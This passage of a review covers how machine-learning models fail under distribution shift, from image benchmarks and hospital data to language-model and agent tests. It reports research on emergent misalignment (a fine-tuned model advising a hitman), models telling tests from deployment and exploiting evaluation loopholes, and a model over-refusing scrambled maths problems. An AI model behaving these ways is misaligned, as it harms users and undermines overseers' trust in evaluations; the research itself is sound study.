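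The figures above come from networks whose training settings the team chose for high accuracy at the fourth hospital. When the team chose the settings using only the three training hospitals, as a developer without outside data would have to, familiar accuracy became even more misleading, rising to 98.7 percent while accuracy at the fifth hospital fell to 65.8 percent. Familiar accuracy is also higher because its test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so the two sets are not fully independent. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) still uses these data but avoids this problem by keeping the patients in its training and internal test sets separate.

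Performance also drops on the other WILDS datasets. For identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, macro-F1 fell from 47 to 31 when the cameras were in new places. A model that detects toxic online comments was right 92.2 percent of the time on average, but only 56.0 percent of the time on the subgroup where it did worst (worst-group accuracy). The subgroups are comments, toxic or not, that mention a particular demographic identity. The WILDS team selected datasets with large drops, so these figures do not show the effect of a typical shift. The team also tried several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, but left them out after finding only modest losses.

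### The trend line and effective robustness

The drops on the rebuilt ImageNet are large but remarkably orderly. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percent.

The fit is better still after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1.

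Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new test set is harder on average but has the same spread of difficulty, every classifier's transformed score falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.34 gives accuracies of 72.9, 67.1, 62.2, 43.0 and 23.5 percent for the five models in the table, all within about a point of their measured scores. A single number therefore describes almost the whole shift, although it doesn't explain why the images are harder.

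The line also changes what should count as robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine a model that scores 80 percent on the ordinary test and 75 on shifted data, and another that scores 90 and 76. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but only because it is more accurate in general. They define effective robustness as

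ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model. On the rebuilt ImageNet line, the first model would be expected to score 68.6 and the second 79.7, so their effective robustness would be +6.4 and −3.7 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. On natural shifts, most models designed for robustness were about as accurate as their standard test accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet, meaning accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts, had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to small adversarial changes.

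A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same kind of network with ordinary training. They had lost so much accuracy on ordinary data that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the shifted frames.

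*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. It measured the fit by R², which is 1 when every point lies on a line. R² was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, fell on the same line.

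The results show both a large drop in accuracy and a tight relation between the old and new scores. Domain adaptation theory does not predict this pattern. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues only limits how far the new error can exceed the old one, so any pattern of scores within that limit is compatible with it.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

The hospital data are the clearest exception. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new hospital. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. For the animal photographs, R² was 0.881 among networks first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 among those trained from scratch.

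Their explanation for some of the exceptions starts from an idealised case in which the examples of two labels form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ. This multiplies the transformed accuracy of any linear classifier by α/γ, so all such classifiers fall on one line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model at 90 percent falls to 82 and a model at 80 percent falls to 72. The shift may also move the clouds a fixed distance in a random direction. With enough dimensions, that direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on, so the move has little effect. But an adversary who knows the model can choose a direction that does affect its accuracy, and the classifiers then no longer fall on one line.

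The line can also fail if the clouds are wider in some directions than in others and the shift changes their proportions. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images is such a shift, because the noise affects every pixel independently, while pixels in real images are strongly correlated. R² was only 0.44 with this noise, but rose to 0.93 when the team used noise with the same correlations as the images. This supports the explanation for noise, but nobody has shown that it also explains the hospital results.

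Models that are more accurate on a standard test are sometimes less accurate on shifted data. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) assembled 1,000 correctly labelled images, evenly divided among the CIFAR-10 categories, on which accuracy fell as ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. The images were picked to have this effect, so they prove only that it is possible. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text, did not show the reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can cause such a reversal. They also proved, for linear classifiers, when these conditions lead to a large error on shifted data. Both conditions are common in data collected outside a laboratory.

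*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. Where the networks' accuracy on original and shifted data followed a tight line, their agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Developers could then estimate accuracy in a new setting from unlabelled data. Where the accuracy line was loose, as with the hospitals, the agreement line was also loose, so developers would know not to trust the estimate. This pattern held across eight datasets but is not guaranteed, because the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation rule out any method that works from unlabelled data for every shift.

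### Equal scores, different models

Models can still fail unpredictably when accuracy on shifted data follows a line, because researchers can draw the line only after testing several models on labelled data from the new setting. A developer preparing for a sixth hospital has no such data, and the hospital results suggest that accuracy there may not follow a line.

A second kind of unpredictability comes from underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate b and the average length of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, b − 1/D. If that rate is 0.1 per day, b = 0.2 with D = 10 days fits the data as well as b = 1.1 with D = 1 day. The first pair of values implies that about 15 percent of the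 population is infected at the peak, while the second implies 0.4 percent.

The paper then reports the same kind of test on neural networks. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, differing only in their random seed, were trained on ImageNet and scored on the ordinary test, the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
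|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images. Pre-training on 300 million images did not remove the effect. Among 30 copies of a larger network pre-trained this way, the standard deviation of scores was 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

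The differences between seeds are small next to the average loss. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and the seed changes that by a few points either way. ObjectNet scores barely varied, yet two copies with nearly the same score gave different answers on 51 percent of its images, compared with about 25 percent for ordinary ImageNet images from the same categories. Even when the number of errors is predictable, it can be hard to know which images a particular copy will get wrong.

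The problem also appeared in medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their seed, were tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more across copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs could not easily explain the difference. In genetics, 1,000 predictors of eye pressure did about equally well on British participants in a health study, but their ranking on that group was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other participants (0.135).

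Underspecification doesn't always add much uncertainty. Across eight of its datasets, *WILDS* found average standard deviations of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data. It suggests that training on several sources and choosing settings on separate shifted data may have helped keep this gap small. The hospital results complicate that explanation, because the gap there narrowed only through scores at the training hospitals becoming more erratic. With settings chosen on familiar data, the standard deviation was 0.1 points at the training hospitals and 4.9 at the fifth hospital. With settings chosen at the fourth hospital, the figures were 5.2 and 6.4.

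### Texture and shape

A benchmark score can show that a network fails without showing which features it relied on. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People generally go by the shape and see a cat. The network ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 percent, and its next guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

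Texture is a good clue in ordinary photographs, where things with elephant skin are nearly always elephants, so a network that uses it can score well on an ordinary test set. The same network design learned to rely on shape when trained on a version of ImageNet with pictures repainted in random styles, which made texture useless. The preference for texture was therefore not built into the design.

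The experiment also suggests why noise and blur are so damaging, since both destroy fine texture but leave outlines visible. Consistent with this, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding repainted images to the training data lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. A preference for texture can explain only part of the problem, because an error of 69.3 is still high. Repainting also changes more than texture, so the improvement may have other causes.

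### Newer models and untested shifts

Most of these scores belong to networks from 2012 to 2021, so they are a poor guide to the accuracy of current systems. The best network in the 2019 comparison already scored 98.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 95.5 percent on its rebuilt version, so both tests are close to solved. But shift remains a problem for newer designs. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list it among the weaknesses of large pre-trained vision models. In the 2026 leaf tests by Mooraj and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did far worse in the field than in the laboratory when its training on leaves used only laboratory photographs.

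High scores on the old benchmarks are also harder to interpret for models trained on enormous collections of web images. Miller and colleagues note that pre-training blurs the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the collection included sketches, foggy scenes and oddly placed objects, a good score on such images might show only that the model had seen similar ones in training.

Some test sets are hard only for the models used to create them. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on such a test set is weak evidence of progress on other shifts.

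Every benchmark also tests only the changes its designers chose. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise and blur but no hidden objects, rotations or sideways movements, all of which constantly affect images from a camera on a vehicle. In the hospital test, the same networks' accuracy was a further 15 points lower at the fifth hospital than at the fourth, so a developer who had checked only the fourth would have greatly overestimated accuracy at the fifth.

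Real shifts also occur together, and testing them separately can miss the drop in accuracy. In the WILDS satellite data, models that identify buildings and land use did about equally well in every region on images from the training years, but their accuracy differed widely between regions on images from later years.

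## Tests of language models and agents on unfamiliar tasks

Benchmark tests of image classifiers depend on knowing what data a model was trained on. If a network was trained on slides from three hospitals, slides from any other hospital are new to it. Large language models are trained to continue text from much of the public internet, and their developers seldom publish the full training data. When they don't, nobody outside the company can say which questions are out-of-distribution for a model.

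Outsiders also can't rule out test leakage, in which the training data included the test questions, perhaps with their answers. Recall can then be mistaken for generalisation. The risk is greatest for popular tests such as GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems.

Researchers try to prevent models from answering from memory by altering known questions so that a remembered answer is wrong, writing new questions after a model's training has ended, or putting ordinary questions into formats that rarely occur in text.

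### Altered school problems

In the best-known test of altered problems, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each, giving 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range on the altered sets. The team suggested leakage as one possible explanation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

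Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65 percent. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same problem without the clause did not generally restore its accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

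Some of the evidence for that conclusion is weak. Much of the spread between sets, which the team emphasized, could be luck. It was more than 12 points for one model, Gemma2-9B, but a model with an 80 percent chance of solving each problem would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst of 50 such sets. The 21 results also aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original problems. If the numbers in those problems happened to be slightly easier, most models' scores would shift in the same direction.

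Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, object that a model can reason correctly about a problem with new numbers and still get the arithmetic wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers close to the original ranges. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) adds that some of the problems may be ambiguous, which testing them on people would show, and that the altered versions are now public and may also have leaked into training data. These objections don't explain the kiwi answers, which are plain mistakes.

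Newer models make fewer such mistakes. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems at graded levels of severity to produce 4,473 new ones. The scores below are accuracy in percent, and those for the altered problems give more weight to problems whose text changed most.

| Model | Unaltered | Irrelevant sentences added | Conflicting instructions added |
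|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.6 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 94.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 72.9 | 56.1 |

The two strongest models also handled rewording, misspellings and odd layout. Golsefid's irrelevant sentences differ from the kiwi clause, so the results are only loosely comparable with those from 2024. The conflicting instructions, some of them written as commands from an administrator, are a mild form of attack.

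All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the impossibility. Three of them pointed it out only 7 or 8 percent of the time, and Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, did so 47 percent of the time. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to supply one, but that can't be the whole explanation, because under the same prompt they objected to at least 92 percent of the problems that lacked essential information.

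Small models still lose accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), every model compared scored lower on it than on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9 percent on GSM-Symbolic, and 79.6 percent after training that focused on the logical relations in a problem.

### Ordinary problems in rare formats

Golikov and colleagues applied 13 reversible transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, changing how the text looks but not the mathematics. Some transformations reverse the letters in every word, some alternate words from two problems, and some write the text back and forth across a grid. The prompts included instructions for undoing the change where that wasn't obvious, and a person could do it with pen and paper.

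GPT-5.4 lost 3 percent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 percent. Models with downloadable weights lost much more, up to 54 percent on average, and two of them scored zero on formats that break words into single letters. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, so these zero scores may reflect trouble reading the problem more than trouble reasoning about it. The team also marked answers wrong if they ran past a length limit, and unscrambling text makes answers longer.

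Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attack. A refusal leaves the user without an answer whatever the cause, but the loss is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the problems.

Even strong models can be sensitive to format. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns.

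### New and unsolved problems

Evidence from new problems is much more favourable to the models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that leading systems have reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. In late 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original research-level problems. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the best score on it by early March 2026 was 31.3 percent, by GPT-5.2, which stronger models have since replaced.

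Unsolved problems protect even better against leakage, because they have no known answers to leak. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose solutions a program can check. GPT-5.4 Pro and two configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol produced novel solutions. The other six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no comparable progress on the unsolved problems.

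These successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only replay steps they have seen. An unsolved problem may be solvable with a familiar method, so it can be new to mathematicians without being far from the training data. But mathematicians also get many of their new results by combining known methods.

Bengio and colleagues call current performance "jagged" because systems that answer expert-level questions still have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Users therefore cannot reliably predict where a model will fail from how hard a task is for people.

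### Keeping the skill but not the goal

A low score in a new setting can mean that a system has lost its skill, or that it has kept the skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the second case in CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

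They called this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct here, unlike in the boat-racing game, where the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the coin, and the goal was underspecified.

The formal definition has two parts. Reward in the new setting must be low, and the agent's path τ must satisfy

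p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ),

where p_agt is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue various goals, and p_dev is its probability averaged over mechanical rules with no goal. The team computed these quantities in a small grid world. For CoinRun they inferred the goal from behaviour, and ran extra tests which favoured "move right" over the rival description "move to the wall".

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level would collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that lets the agent recover the right goal by continuing to learn in the new levels without reward information.

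The first two remedies require someone to notice in advance which features always occur together, and a complicated task may have many such features. The intended goal can also be unclear. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. That is an error only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and nothing in the training showed which was intended.

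### Emergent misalignment

Companies often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job. In February 2025 researchers reported that this can change how the model behaves on matters unrelated to the job. The full account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

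Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and coherence. About 20 percent of the answers were misaligned. For instance, the model suggested that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

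Betley and colleagues used several comparison models to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most telling comparison used the same insecure code, but the users in the training examples explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The effect disappeared, so the code alone can't be responsible. The team hypothesizes that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind the answers.

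Other kinds of fine-tuning had similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

The effect is well established, but the percentages are rough. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies still copy the original method, with a handful of questions and a fixed cut-off score, and that the rate depends on the questions, the cut-off and the judging model. They built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and used it on eight models fine-tuned on 13 training sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in the kinds of bad behaviour they showed. The team fine-tuned each model only once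 on each set, so some of those differences may be due to the random seed.

Surface features of the data can also mislead. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B. Forty good examples seemed to reverse it and protect the model against relapse, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

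### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

The leading explanation is that a model learns many characters from its training text, including villains, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens one of the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern pushed the original model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) did the same in four open models. Adjusting single patterns caused as many as 62 percent of a normal model's answers to be misaligned, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. Among a million web documents, those that best matched the patterns were stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing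 Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted such a pattern before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the pattern is a cause of misalignment rather than a by-product.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the only cause, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the model partly loses its ability to keep different characters apart.

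Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the fine-tuning data and reject explanations based on evil characters. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 questions was to that data. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. The team grouped the questions and chose the network layer that gave the best fit, so the relation for single questions is probably weaker. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will later answer badly.

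Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average. When they told a model to act evil, distance from the fine-tuning data no longer consistently predicted harm.

That last result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning turns the whole model into a villain. Fine-tuning could still strengthen a villainous pattern mainly on questions that resemble the new data, which would fit both sets of findings. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on a different combination of models and data, so nobody has yet been able to test them properly against one another.

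### Average success and consistency

Misalignment can also depend on a model's task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-like tests but not when it worked as an agent. Agents take many steps on their own, such as running commands or clicking through a website, and one bad step can ruin the result.

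Benchmarks for agents usually report average success, which doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50 percent, but if each tries every task eight times, the first will succeed all eight times on 50 percent of tasks and the second on about 0.4 percent. Someone who knows which tasks the first agent can complete can rely on it for those, but can't rely on the second agent for any task.

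*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early measurement in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of its attempts at retail customer-service tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts at only 25 percent of the tasks. The second figure would have been about 2 percent if the model had the same chance of success on every task, and 61 percent if it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. The actual result falls between the two, so the model was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

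Stronger models still fail on some attempts at tasks they complete on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested Agent S3, a system that operates a computer using GPT-5. In ten attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks and every time on about 36 percent, so its results varied on roughly 42 percent. The paper attributes the inconsistency to chance during execution, unclear instructions and variation in the agent's approach. It also reports that agents now complete more tasks than the human baseline on OSWorld, a standard test of computer use.

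Training can make agents more consistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on shorter and longer stretches of example work. The agent trained on the shortest stretches solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 15 of them in only one or two of eight attempts. Tripling the length mostly made success on such tasks more repeatable.

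Measures of how long a task an AI system can handle also don't show how consistently it performs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and found that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. *Beyond pass@1* points out that a model with a steady method and one that swings between complete success and disaster can have the same 50 percent success rate.

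### From test results to real use

Repeating a task a few times can reveal common inconsistency but is likely to miss rare failures. An agent that succeeds in all ten trials of a task could still, at 95 percent confidence, have a failure rate as high as 26 percent. A project funded by Schmidt Sciences' philanthropic programme *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", meaning 99.999 percent reliability. Checking that rate by repetition alone would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

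A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't help.

The hardest obstacle is still the lack of access to training data. Li and colleagues could measure how far a question lay from the fine-tuning data because they had that data. Outsiders can't do the same for a commercial model's original training data, which they don't have. When such a model fails on an altered problem, they often can't tell whether the problem was unfamiliar or merely harder. They also can't tell how new a problem was if the model solves it.

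## Failures recorded in hospitals and on roads

Records of deployed systems include inputs that nobody chose for a test, and they show the consequences for patients, passengers and staff. Accuracy on the WILDS tissue slides can fall by more than 20 points when the slides come from a new hospital, but no benchmark would show nurses retaking photographs because the software rejected them.

Such records are also harder to interpret than experiments. Two hospitals differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure without a controlled comparison. Often nobody outside the company knows how many times a system ran, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate, and many failures never reach a public record.

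### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 stored chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Using stored X-rays put no patient at risk and allowed some controlled comparisons. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

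| Training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but much lower on each hospital's images alone. The pooled score is inflated because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of NIH's. If a random patient with pneumonia is paired with a random patient without it, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in nearly three-quarters of pairs. A network can rank all those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

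A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

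The results on the original data are less clear. Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons, and the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 there has a margin of error from 0.745 to 0.885. The network trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana. Pooling the original data did no evident harm there, but it made the score on images from the training hospitals misleading.

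Several kinds of shift occurred together. Pneumonia was more common in some places than others (label shift), and the hospital's marks stopped predicting it in Indiana. The labels also differed in meaning (a form of concept shift), because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports was more likely to count possible pneumonia as a case. A test on local X-rays would have caught the large drop, but there were too few cases to detect a small one. Scoring the model separately on the two familiar hospitals would have exposed the inflated figure without outside data.

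### Covid detectors

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many teams published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. Many of them had taken images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled this way to see what the networks learned. Their infected group came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their uninfected group came from the NIH images.

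The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Maps of the regions that influenced the networks' estimates often highlighted the markers that label a patient's left or right side. To check whether the markers affected the estimates, the team swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The estimates moved towards the diagnosis that usually went with the marker, and they moved more than they did after swaps of random patches of the same size.

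DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. X-rays printed in papers might show unusually clear disease, which would make the Spanish task different. The team therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, but the gap in performance remained.

Training on data from a single region did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on the Spanish images did well on them but poorly on the American and web images.

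A local test would have revealed the loss of half the performance, but some of the remaining performance also came from shortcuts. The networks relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both datasets. A network can also recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, and if more men than women have the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, this helps it score above chance at both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of Covid.

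Later work traced part of the problem to how the data was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection from computer scientists. Neither clue was present in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could contain other shortcuts. A systematic review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

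### Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using Epic Systems' sepsis model when outsiders tested it, unlike the Covid networks, which were replicas built for a study. Epic is a large supplier of health-record software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's model calculates a risk score from a patient's records every 15 minutes and can alert staff.

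In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model issued alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Alerts for a random 18 percent of patients would have caught about 18 percent of cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by much. Only 12 percent of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

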